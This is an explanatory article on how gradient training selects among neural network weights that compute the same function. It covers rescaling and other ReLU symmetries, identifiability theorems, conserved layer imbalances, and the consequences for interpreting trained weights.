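# How gradient training selects among neural network weights that compute the same function

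## What does it mean for training to choose between equivalent weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the function fits a set of examples. Many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, so knowing a network's output for every input does not reveal which setting it has. Training always ends at one particular setting, and people who study trained networks often read those weights as a record of what the network has learned. How much they can conclude from the weights depends on whether training ends at that setting predictably or could just as easily have ended at an equivalent one.

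The simplest networks with this property have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max{0, z}, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. For an input x, usually a list of numbers, such a network computes

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Each row of the matrix W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, and the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. The constant vectors b₁ and b₂ are the biases, which the word "weights" usually includes. ReLU(W₁x + b₁) contains one number per hidden neuron, and these numbers are the network's hidden activations, or hidden activity, for the input x.

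A single neuron with one input and no biases shows the problem. It computes f(x) = a·ReLU(wx), where w is the incoming weight and a is the outgoing weight. If w is positive and wa = 6, the output is 6x for positive x and 0 for negative x, whatever the individual values of w and a.

| Setting (w, a) | Hidden activity at x = 1 | Hidden activity at x = 2 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 2 | w² + a² |
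|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 37 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| (√6, √6) | 2.45 | 4.90 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

The three settings agree on every input, not just the two in the table, even though the hidden neuron responds more than twice as strongly in the last row as in the first. They agree because ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z) for every positive s, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by s and dividing its outgoing weights by s leaves the output unchanged. In a wider network, each hidden neuron can be rescaled by its own positive factor. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (Terin, 2026) tests this on a trained network with 20 hidden neurons. Across 200 random choices of the factors, the average change in the output never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

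Most of the terms defined here are standard and are set out in the survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A parameter symmetry is a transformation of the weights, such as the rescaling just described, that leaves the output unchanged on every possible input. The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings reachable from it by a stated family of symmetries. In the example, the orbit of (1, 6) under rescaling is the curve wa = 6 with both weights positive, which is one branch of a hyperbola. *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) draws it the same way. The fiber of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it, whether or not any known symmetry connects them. The representative is the member of an orbit or fiber at which training ends.

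The orbit and the fiber are the same for the function with wa = 6, but a fiber can be larger than an orbit. The single neuron computes the zero function whenever w = 0 or a = 0, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both in that function's fiber, yet no positive factor turns one into the other. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives less trivial cases in which the fiber is larger than the orbit. It also proves that the familiar symmetries account for the whole fiber on a dense set of weights, meaning that such weights lie arbitrarily close to any setting.

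### Where training comes in

Training uses a loss, which measures how badly the network fits the data. Suppose the data consist of one example, the input 1 with the target 6, and the loss is L = ½(wa − 6)². All three rows of the table have loss zero. More generally, a loss that depends on the weights only through the network's outputs has the same value everywhere on a fiber. If training favours some weights on a fiber over others, the cause must be something other than the value of the loss.

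Gradient descent is the basic training procedure. It starts from random weights θ₀ and repeats the update θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁), where the gradient ∇L is the vector of rates at which the loss changes with each weight, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, described by the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Theorists prove most of their results for gradient flow because it is easier to analyse, though nobody trains a network with it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version used in practice, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes its path noisy.

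Weight decay can be added to any of these. At each step it subtracts from every weight a small amount proportional to that weight, ηλθ, so weights shrink unless the gradient counteracts this. The constant λ sets the strength of the decay, and according to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), λ = 0.1 has become a kind of default for pretraining language models. For plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss. The two differ for Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients, because the penalty's gradient would also enter those averages. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the variant AdamW, which applies the decay directly to the weights.

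Suppose gradient flow runs on the one-neuron example without weight decay. The derivative of the loss is (wa − 6)a with respect to w and (wa − 6)w with respect to a. If (w, a) starts at (1, 1), the two derivatives are equal, so the weights stay equal and the flow stops at (√6, √6). If it starts at (3, 0), the flow stops at (√12, √3), or about (3.46, 1.73), because gradient flow keeps w² − a² at its starting value, here 9. This is one case of a general law that Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derive from symmetries of the loss in *Neural Mechanics*. Both runs fit the data perfectly and compute the same function.

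Training "chooses" between equivalent weights only in the sense that the procedure, run from a given start, ends at one point of the fiber rather than another, without comparing them.

A preference that comes from the training procedure and appears nowhere in the loss is called implicit bias. Most work on implicit bias concerns the choice between different functions that fit the training examples. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys this work, focusing on why networks do well on new data. When a network has more weights than training examples, many functions fit the examples, and some predict new cases far better than others. In linear regression, for instance, gradient flow converges to the solution nearest to the starting weights. The choice between members of one fiber doesn't affect predictions, because their outputs are identical on new data as well.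 The linear-regression rule doesn't carry over to this choice either. The point on the curve wa = 6 nearest to (3, 0) is roughly (3.71, 1.62), but the flow ends at a different point.

Weight decay is easier to interpret because it explicitly favors smaller values of the quantity in the table's last column. That quantity is smallest on the curve at (√6, √6).

Which of the equivalent weights training reaches affects what happens if training continues. *Unit-Consistent (UC) Adjoint for GSD and Backprop in Deep Learning Applications* (2026) points out that gradient descent can behave very differently from equivalent starting weights. In the example, the weights (1, 6), (2, 3) and (√6, √6) all compute the same function. If the target moves from 6 to 7, one step with η = 0.01 raises the output at x = 1 to 6.37 from (1, 6), to 6.13 from (2, 3), and to 6.12 from (√6, √6), so the three networks no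 longer compute the same function.

### What an interpreter reads

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm inside a trained network from its weights and activations. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) say that a central obstacle is the existence of many equivalent weights. They call parameters and activations "an obfuscated view" of the features a network computes with.

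A network with two neurons shows how comparing activations can mislead. One neuron responds to positive inputs and the other to negative inputs, and together they compute 6|x|. Suppose the positive neuron has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 6, and the negative neuron has incoming weight −3 and outgoing weight 2. For inputs of the same size, the negative neuron then responds three times as strongly as the positive one. If the incoming weights are instead 3 and −1 and the outgoing weights 2 and 6, the network still computes 6|x|, but the positive neuron responds three times as strongly. An explanation of the network based on which neuron is more active therefore describes the particular weights rather than the function.

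Larger networks allow much more than this. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer linear networks, which have no ReLU between the layers, on a task that places items in a hierarchy. It shows that weights can solve the task perfectly while the hidden responses to the items trace the shape of an elephant. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden layers of ReLU networks using the representational similarity matrix (RSM), the table of inner products between a layer's responses to each pair of inputs. Neuroscientists use the same table to compare networks with brains. The paper shows that two networks with spare neurons can compute exactly the same function and have nearly uncorrelated RSMs.

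Gradients can also mislead, because they can differ between weights that compute the same function. In the one-neuron example, the loss is six times as sensitive to w as to a at the setting (1, 6), and equally sensitive to both at (√6, √6). Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested whether this matters in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that set how strongly each position in a text draws on the others, and engineers sometimes rank the heads by gradient size to decide which to delete. A head's attention scores depend on two of its weight matrices, the query and key matrices, only through their product, so one can be scaled up and the other scaled down without changing the scores. Kim rescaled the heads this way, confirmed that the predictions had not changed, and ranked the heads again.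 Across 66 such tests on language-understanding tasks, the median overlap between the old and new top three was one head.

The largest effect in 14 pruning tests came from ELECTRA, a language model that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative. The rankings before and after rescaling disagreed on four of the 22 heads to delete. One of the pruned models scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, about what random guessing would score on a two-way task. Because this was the most extreme result, it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

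Braun and colleagues chose the elephant weights deliberately, and Kim chose the rescalings, so neither result shows that training would end at such weights if left alone. Kim also reports that in eight publicly released models, the factors needed to equalise the norms of the paired matrices all lay between 0.837 and 1.077. The orbit allows any positive factor, so these models are close to balance in a way that a random pick from the orbit would be unlikely to produce. Kim's own reading is more pessimistic, stressing that some imbalance is present even when nobody has introduced it. Rankings changed under even the mildest rescalings Kim tested, so being close to balance may not be enough for every use.

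### Three questions that sound alike

A network's function never uniquely determines its weights if the network has a working hidden neuron. In the one-neuron example, (1, 6) and (2, 3) give the same function. Mathematicians therefore ask whether the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling the neurons, and call the weights identifiable when it does. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that nearly every ReLU architecture has an open set of identifiable weights, though not all weights are identifiable. Even when they are, the function leaves one positive factor per hidden neuron undetermined. In the one-neuron example, it determines that the product of w and a is 6, but not their individual values.

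The main question here is whether the function and the training recipe together determine the weights, which is called practical identifiability. It is a stricter requirement than identifiability because the rescaling factors must also be determined, leaving only the labels of the neurons open. However, the recipe provides information beyond the function itself. It includes the architecture, the data, the optimizer with its step size and weight decay, and the rule for drawing the initial weights. It excludes the random numbers drawn in a particular run, because anyone who had them could find the weights simply by repeating the training.

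Training can narrow the choice of weights to different degrees. Suppose an observer knows that gradient flow produced the function 6·ReLU(x) and that both initial weights were at most 3 in size. Then w² − a² lies between −9 and 9, and w can be anything from about 1.73 to 3.46. If the initial weights were at most 0.01 in size, w lies within about 0.00001 of √6, so the observer knows it for any practical purpose. Terin writes that gradient-based methods do not uniquely select a representative within an orbit. That is right as long as the initial weights are unrestricted, but the example shows that limiting their size can greatly narrow the range of possible final weights.

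The usual rules for initial weights treat all hidden neurons alike, and so does gradient training. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that independent runs of the same recipe therefore end at different members of the permutation orbit, so the same feature may be in neuron 5 of one network and neuron 80 of another. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) states that separately trained networks often converge to reordered copies of one solution.

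Two training runs can end at slightly different functions, in which case their weights must also differ. This isn't evidence against practical identifiability, which concerns only what can be inferred about the weights once the function is known. Runs whose weights differ by more than relabelling count against it only if they compute the same function. If every run ended at the same weights after relabelling, the training recipe alone would determine those weights, and practical identifiability would follow.

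## Which different weights compute the same function?

Rescaling a neuron is one of several ways to change a network's weights without changing the function it computes. The table lists the main ones for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Each row gives two settings of the weights that produce the same output for every input x. An equivalence is continuous if the weights can move along it in arbitrarily small steps, and discrete otherwise.

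| Equivalence | Two settings, one function | Type | Effect on hidden activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 1) = 3·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x) | Discrete | Same responses, in different neurons |
| Rescaling | 6·ReLU(x − 2) = 3·ReLU(2x − 4) | Continuous | Responses grow or shrink |
| Zero outgoing weight | 6·ReLU(x) + 0·ReLU(x) = 6·ReLU(x) + 0·ReLU(5x − 3) | Continuous | The unused neuron can respond to anything |
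| Duplicated neurons | 2·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x) = 5·ReLU(x) + 1·ReLU(x) | Continuous | None |
| Opposite pair | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(5 − x) + 5 | Continuous | Neurons switch on at a different point |
| Flipped group | ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(−x − 2) = ReLU(2 − x) + ReLU(x + 2) − 4 | Discrete | Neurons respond on the other side of their switching point |

A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero is redundant too. It outputs the constant ReLU(b), which the output bias can supply instead.

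Two ReLU neurons are duplicates if the incoming weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. Moving outgoing weight between them doesn't change their responses, but combining this with rescaling can. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(5x) equals ReLU(3x) + ReLU(3x), but at x = 1 the neurons respond with 1 and 5 in the first network and with 3 and 3 in the second. If all the outgoing weight moves to one neuron, the other no longer affects the output, so its incoming weights can be anything.

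The last two rows follow from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. If two neurons have opposite incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, their combined output is a straight line. The line has no kink, so the output doesn't show where the neurons switch on. At x = 1, the activations of the pair in the table are 1 and 0 in one setting and 0 and 4 in the other.

Flipping a neuron means reversing the signs of its incoming weights and bias, which turns a·ReLU(z) into a·ReLU(−z). By the same identity, this changes the output by −az. That usually alters the function, but if several neurons flip together and their changes add up to a constant, the output bias can cancel it. In the table, the two values of z are x − 2 and −x − 2, which sum to −4. At x = 0, both neurons output 0 before the flip and 2 after it.

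Many more weight changes preserve the function in a linear network than in a ReLU network. Zhao and colleagues note that for any invertible matrix G, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. For example, a network that copies two inputs to two outputs can have the hidden activity (x₁, x₂), or it can have (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and recover x₁ by subtraction. With 100 hidden neurons, G contains 10,000 free numbers, whereas rescaling a ReLU layer of that width involves only 100.

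### Uniqueness with one hidden layer

The oldest uniqueness theorems concern tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function that was common before ReLU. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all of a neuron's weights has no effect on the function. For example, 3·tanh(2x) = −3·tanh(−2x). Sussmann (1992) and Fefferman (1994) found conditions under which these sign flips and permutations of neurons are the only equivalences. Sussmann's result applies to minimal networks, those for which no smaller network computes the same function. Only finitely many weight settings of a minimal network compute the same function, and they all have the same norm.

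ReLU networks also always have rescaling. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020) proved that permutation and rescaling are the only equivalences for generic weights of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network. Almost all weights are generic, and the exceptions are those that satisfy special coincidences. Zhao and colleagues describe the exceptions as cases where two neurons have the same boundary, the set of inputs where a neuron switches on or off. That description is too narrow, because the flipped group in the table has two different boundaries, at 2 and −2.

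Ramakrishnan gives a less obvious case with two inputs:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

= ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

The three boundaries are different lines. At the origin both networks output −6, but all three neurons are inactive in one network and active in the other. The example also contradicts a lemma by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), because it satisfies the lemma's conditions but the two weight settings differ by more than permutation and rescaling.

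Ramakrishnan classifies all such cases as follows. If two networks with a single output compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a larger network that computes zero. Removing its unused and constant neurons and merging its duplicates leaves only neurons that each create a kink along their boundary. Only another neuron with the same boundary can cancel that kink, and it must face the opposite way because neurons facing the same way have already merged. The remaining neurons therefore form opposite pairs, each pair computes a linear function, and these functions must add up to zero. So the table, together with constant neurons, covers every equivalence for one hidden layer. Networks with several outputs need the same comparison for each output.

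By the same argument, permutation and rescaling are the only equivalences for a single-output network if every outgoing weight is nonzero, no two neurons have the same boundary, and the neurons' slopes cannot cancel. A neuron's slope is its outgoing weight times its vector of incoming weights. Slopes cancel if some of them, each added or subtracted once, give zero. In the two-input example, the slopes are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which add up to zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet all three conditions with probability one.

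### Recovering a deep network from its boundaries

The boundary where a neuron in the first hidden layer switches on is a straight line if the network has two inputs, and a hyperplane if it has more. A second-layer neuron's boundary bends where it crosses a first-layer boundary, because the slope of one of the neuron's inputs changes there. Rolnick and Kording (2020) used these bends to reconstruct deep ReLU networks from their outputs. Where two boundaries cross and only one bends, the bent one belongs to the later layer. The positions of the boundaries then determine the incoming weights up to scale.

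This works only if the boundaries of neurons in adjacent layers cross and every boundary changes the slope of the output. Grillo and Montúfar point out that the theorem guarantees uniqueness only among weights that satisfy these conditions, and that it does not determine on which side of its boundary each neuron in the last hidden layer is active. They remove this ambiguity by excluding cancellations of the kind in Ramakrishnan's example.

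Two other results establish that identifiable weights exist in particular deep architectures. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved uniqueness among generic weights for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. Grigsby and colleagues studied networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem requires only that the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, and its uniqueness result holds among all weights, generic or not.

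The proof builds a suitable network layer by layer. Within a chosen region of inputs, the boundaries of one layer run nearly parallel without touching, and each boundary of the next layer crosses all of them. At least one neuron in every layer is active for every input in the region, because if a whole layer were inactive, the output would not depend on the earlier layers. All these properties survive small changes to the weights, so the construction produces an open set of weights, which contains a small ball around each of its points. A final step discards any functions that non-generic weights could also compute.

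A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 25 weights and biases, and each of its six hidden neurons has a rescaling factor. Its functions form a 19-dimensional family, six dimensions fewer than the number of parameters, so at identifiable weights rescaling accounts for every continuous change to the weights that preserves the function. The theorem doesn't cover layers with a single neuron, and Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such layers have no identifiable weights.

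### Neurons that never switch off

Unlike the networks covered by Sussmann's theorem, a deep ReLU network can have no redundant neurons and still have weights that are not identifiable. Neurons after the first hidden layer receive only the outputs of other ReLU neurons, which are never negative. If such a neuron has positive incoming weights and a positive bias, it is always active and acts as a linear neuron.

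Several always-active neurons can therefore mix as freely as neurons in a linear network. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the first layer. Suppose one second-layer neuron computes 2y₁ + y₂, another computes y₁ + 2y₂, and each feeds a separate output. The first neuron can compute 3y₁ + 3y₂ instead if the first output subtracts the second neuron's response. Neither output changes, and the weights into both neurons are still positive. Grillo and Montúfar prove that such mixing can be possible even when no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. Their theorem covers networks with at least two hidden layers, at least four neurons in the last hidden layer, and at least two in every other layer, including the output.

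Always-active neurons also make flips easier. For one hidden layer with unrestricted inputs, flips require exact cancellation, which random weights never satisfy. But for y ≥ 0,

ReLU(y − 1) + 3y = ReLU(1 − y) + 4y − 1.

Here the always-active neuron absorbs the linear change caused by the flip, so no coincidence is needed. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) works out when this is possible for layers with non-negative inputs. If a layer has as many always-active neurons as inputs, and at least as many outputs as inputs, every neuron that switches on and off can face either way. Ten such neurons have 1,024 possible combinations of directions.

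The same analysis applies to first layers when the data are non-negative, as pixel brightness usually is. If networks are compared only on inputs from such a restricted range, more neurons are active on every input and more weight settings compute the same function.

### Hidden hyperplanes

Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a complete description of the generic weights in a fiber for one family of deep networks. These networks have two hidden layers, and the first is no wider than the input, a shape they call a bottleneck. (They count the output layer as the third.) For generic weights in such a network, only the signs in the second layer matter. Arrange that layer's weights in a table with one row per second-layer neuron, one column per first-layer neuron, and a final column for the biases. When the first layer has at least two neurons, the weights fail to be identifiable exactly when at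 least one of these patterns occurs:

- A row is entirely negative. That neuron is never active, so its weights can vary.
- A row is entirely positive. That neuron is always active, so its bias can increase while the output bias decreases. For y ≥ 0, ReLU(y + 1) equals ReLU(y + 3) − 2.
- One column belonging to a first-layer neuron is entirely positive, and every other entry in the table is negative. The second layer then hides that neuron's boundary.

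In a chain of two neurons, the second can hide the point where the first switches on. If the first computes y = ReLU(x) and the second computes ReLU(y − 2), the output is ReLU(x − 2), which has a kink at x = 2 but none at x = 0, where the first neuron switches on. The output is the same if the first neuron computes ReLU(x + 3) and the second ReLU(y − 5), although the first neuron's response at x = 1 is then 4 instead of 1. More generally, the first neuron can switch on anywhere up to x = 2, as long as the second neuron's bias compensates. In wider networks, negative weights from the other first-layer neurons keep the second layer at zero wherever the shift would otherwise change the output.

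If the second layer has at least two neurons, a hidden boundary can move but not turn. With a single second-layer neuron, even its direction can change. For all x₁ and x₂,

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1).

On the left, one first-layer neuron responds to x₁. On the right, the matching neuron responds to the difference between x₁ and x₂.

A hidden boundary can slide continuously without changing the function, but turning it in this way takes a discrete jump. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that neither equivalence produces a quantity that gradient flow conserves, whereas the freedom of always-active neurons does. Their description also leads to an algorithm that decides whether two sets of generic weights in a bottleneck network compute the same function, in time polynomial in the network's size.

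Checking the sign patterns of each pair of neighbouring layers separately doesn't establish that a deeper network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that there are networks with three hidden layers in which the first and second layers together are identifiable, and so are the second and third, but all three together are not.

For example, let the first layer compute y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂). The second computes h₁ = ReLU(2y₁ − y₂ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(−y₁ + 2y₂ + 1), and the third has one neuron, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). Both pairs of neighbouring layers avoid the three sign patterns. If we consider the second layer on its own, its inputs can take any value, and y₁ = y₂ = −3 would make h₁ and h₂ zero and silence the third-layer neuron. In the full network y₁ and y₂ are never negative, so h₁ + h₂ is always at least 2 and the third-layer neuron is always active. A change to that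 neuron's bias can therefore be cancelled by changing the output bias, but we can only see this by considering all three layers together.

### Do trained weights fall in the identifiable set?

None of these theorems involves training. The open set of identifiable weights that Grillo and Montúfar found could be a tiny part of weight space, and they list its size as an open question. In networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU, if one generic setting of the weights is identifiable, all generic settings are. This does not hold for ReLU networks, where a single architecture can have open sets of both identifiable and non-identifiable weights. The non-identifiable weights have zero volume in ReLU networks with one hidden layer but can have substantial volume in those with two.

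For bottleneck networks, Gegenfurtner and colleagues bound the identifiable fraction of a ball centred at zero. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, the fraction is between 99.0% and 99.5%. With two neurons in the first hidden layer and ten in the second, it is at most 26%. The fraction is lower when the first layer is narrow because a row with few entries is more likely to have entries that all share the same sign. In experiments summarised by Zhao and colleagues, Grigsby and colleagues likewise found that networks were less likely to have extra equivalences when the input and layers were wider, and more likely when the networks were deeper.

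The 99% figure applies to weights drawn uniformly from the ball, for which each sign is a fair coin toss. Nothing guarantees that training preserves this. Suppose, as an invented example, that training left each second-layer weight and bias negative with probability 0.9, independently of the others. In the network with ten neurons per layer, a given row of eleven entries would be entirely negative about 31% of the time, and the chance that no row was entirely negative would be about 2%. We can therefore infer little about trained weights from the large identifiable fraction of the space unless we know something about where training ends.

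Weights can also be identifiable in theory but hard to determine in practice. If a neuron's outgoing weight is 0.001 rather than zero, its incoming weight affects the function, but doubling the incoming weight from 1 to 2 changes the output at x = 1 by only 0.001. Someone who knew the outputs to two decimal places couldn't distinguish the two settings.

For a trained bottleneck network with generic weights, the signs in the second layer determine whether those particular weights are identifiable. No comparably simple test is known for networks with wider first layers, where Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect the number of cases to grow exponentially.

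## Why does gradient flow preserve the balance between layers?

The function and the training recipe can determine the weights only if the recipe fixes the scale of each hidden ReLU neuron. Gradient flow does this by keeping each neuron's imbalance, ‖w‖² − ‖a‖², constant during training. Here w contains the neuron's incoming weights and bias, a contains its outgoing weights, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w.

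The derivation needs only the fact that rescaling doesn't change the loss. With all other weights held fixed, every s > 0 satisfies

L(sw, a/s) = L(w, a).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on s, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to s is zero. At s = 1, the chain rule gives

w·∂L/∂w − a·∂L/∂a = 0.

Under gradient flow, dw/dt = −∂L/∂w and da/dt = −∂L/∂a. The squared norms therefore change at the rates

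d‖w‖²/dt = −2w·∂L/∂w and d‖a‖²/dt = −2a·∂L/∂a.

By the previous equation these rates are equal, so

d/dt(‖w‖² − ‖a‖²) = 0.

*Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the same argument for whole layers.

In the one-neuron network with loss ½(wa − 6)², the weights (w, a) = (2, 0.1) give an output of 0.2 at x = 1, which is 5.8 too low. So w grows at the rate 5.8 × 0.1 = 0.58 and a at the rate 5.8 × 2 = 11.6. Although a grows twenty times as fast as w, w² and a² both grow at the rate 2.32.

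The law also has a geometric form. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that the loss is constant along a rescaling orbit, and that a gradient is always perpendicular to the directions in which the loss is constant. Gradient flow therefore never moves the weights along the orbit. In the example, the orbits are hyperbolas of constant wa. The flow follows hyperbolas of constant w² − a², which cross the orbits at right angles.

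*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves the law by tracing the gradient backwards through the network. For a single training example, let h be the neuron's response and let δ contain the rates at which the loss changes with each input to the next layer. Both squared norms then change at the rate −2h(a·δ). If the neuron is inactive on the example, h is zero and neither norm changes. The two rates are equal on every example, so they are also equal when averaged over any set of examples. The law therefore holds for any data and any differentiable loss on the outputs, even if the dataset changes halfway through training.

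ReLU has no derivative at zero, so Du and colleagues allow any slope between those on the two sides of the kink. The choice doesn't affect the result because the slope multiplies an input of zero. The law requires infinitely small steps and no weight decay.

### Layers, convolutions and linear networks

In a network without biases, summing the law over a layer's neurons shows that gradient flow preserves the difference between the total squared weights of neighbouring layers. This layer version also covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Rescaling one neuron would make its weights differ from those it must match at other positions, but scaling a whole layer up and the next one down by the same factor keeps the shared weights equal and leaves the function unchanged. Du and colleagues prove the layer version for any pattern of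 shared or missing weights, counting each shared weight once.

Linear layers obey a stronger law because any invertible matrix G can take the place of the single factor s, turning W₁ into GW₁ and W₂ into W₂G⁻¹. Differentiating the loss with respect to every entry of G at the identity gives a matrix equation in place of the single equation above:

(∂L/∂W₁)W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀ(∂L/∂W₂).

Substituting the gradient flow equations, as before, shows that the whole matrix

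C = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂

stays constant. Its diagonal contains the imbalances of the individual neurons. Each entry off the diagonal compares two neurons: it is the inner product of their incoming weights minus the inner product of their outgoing weights. Arora, Cohen and Hazan had proved this law in 2018 for networks that are linear throughout. Du and colleagues' proof needs only the two neighbouring layers to have no nonlinearity between them.

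### Why only one point on the orbit remains

Suppose we know a ReLU neuron's imbalance c and the product p = ‖w‖‖a‖, which rescaling doesn't change. Substituting ‖a‖ = p/‖w‖ into the definition of c gives a quadratic equation for ‖w‖², whose only positive solution is

‖w‖² = (c + √(c² + 4p²))/2.

If p is positive, exactly one point on the rescaling orbit has the given imbalance. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) use the same formula for a linear neuron in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*.

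The table applies the formula to the one-neuron network with target wa = 6. All four runs end with the same function.

| Start (w, a) | Imbalance c | End (w, a) | w² + a² at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (2.449, 2.449) | 12.00 |
| (2, 0.1) | 3.99 | (2.884, 2.080) | 12.65 |
| (0.1, 2) | −3.99 | (2.080, 2.884) | 12.65 |
| (5, 0.1) | 24.99 | (5.134, 1.169) | 27.72 |

The initial weights alone determine which representative gradient flow selects, because the flow does not reduce an existing imbalance. The sum of squares at the end is √(c² + 4p²), which is smallest when c = 0, so the flow ends at the minimum-norm representative only if it starts balanced. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves a similar result for models that represent tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. The flow keeps such a model at minimum-norm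 points if it starts at one.

In a deep network, the imbalances still determine every neuron's scale, even though rescaling one neuron changes the imbalances of its neighbours. This holds provided nonzero weights or biases link every neuron, directly or through other neurons, to the input, the output or a bias. If we write each rescaling factor as s = eᵗ, half the sum of squared weights is a strictly convex function of the numbers t, and its derivative with respect to a neuron's t is that neuron's imbalance. A strictly convex function can't have the same gradient at two different points, so no two points on the orbit have the same set of imbalances.

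The imbalance can also affect which functions training can reach. Suppose the one-neuron network starts with w = 0.1 and a = −2. Then a² = w² + 3.99 throughout training, so a can never reach zero and change sign. The flow reduces w to zero, the neuron switches off, and the output stays at 0 instead of reaching 6. If training starts from w = 2 and a = −0.1 instead, a passes through zero and the flow ends at (2.884, 2.080). *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) analyses this for networks with one output. It shows that the weights allowed by the conserved imbalances can form several disconnected pieces, and that some initial weights lie on a piece with no global optimum. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) shows that the sign of a also stays fixed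 when the start is exactly balanced and nonzero.

Even when a neuron can reach the target, its imbalance affects how fast it learns. In the one-neuron network, the product z = wa changes at a rate proportional to √(c² + 4z²). At z = 0.2, the neuron that started at (2, 0.1) learns about ten times as fast as a balanced neuron with the same output. In a network with many neurons, such differences can affect which neurons fit which examples, and therefore which function the network learns.

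### How much the initial weights must reveal

Small initial weights make every imbalance small, but how close a neuron ends to balance depends on the size of its imbalance c relative to its final product p. When c is much smaller than p, ‖w‖ differs from its balanced value √p by a fraction of about c/(4p). A neuron therefore ends close to balance if it grows a lot during training, but it can stay far from balance if it hardly grows.

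Du and colleagues tested the layer version on a ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs. They trained it by gradient descent on 1,000 data points for 10,000 steps, starting from two kinds of random weights.

| Start | Squared norms of the three layers at the start (expected) | Squared norms at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 42.90, 43.76, 43.68 |
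| Unbalanced | 10, 1, 0.1 | 55.50, 45.65, 45.46 |

In the unbalanced run, the difference between the first two layers rose only from about 9 to 9.85, but both layers grew, so the ratio between them fell from 10 to about 1.2.

The differences weren't exactly constant, as expected with finite steps. Du and colleagues say the differences stayed below 0.14 in the balanced run, but the final norms they report for the first two layers differ by 0.86. The experiment also measured only layer totals, in which positive and negative imbalances of individual neurons can cancel, so it doesn't show that individual neurons were balanced.

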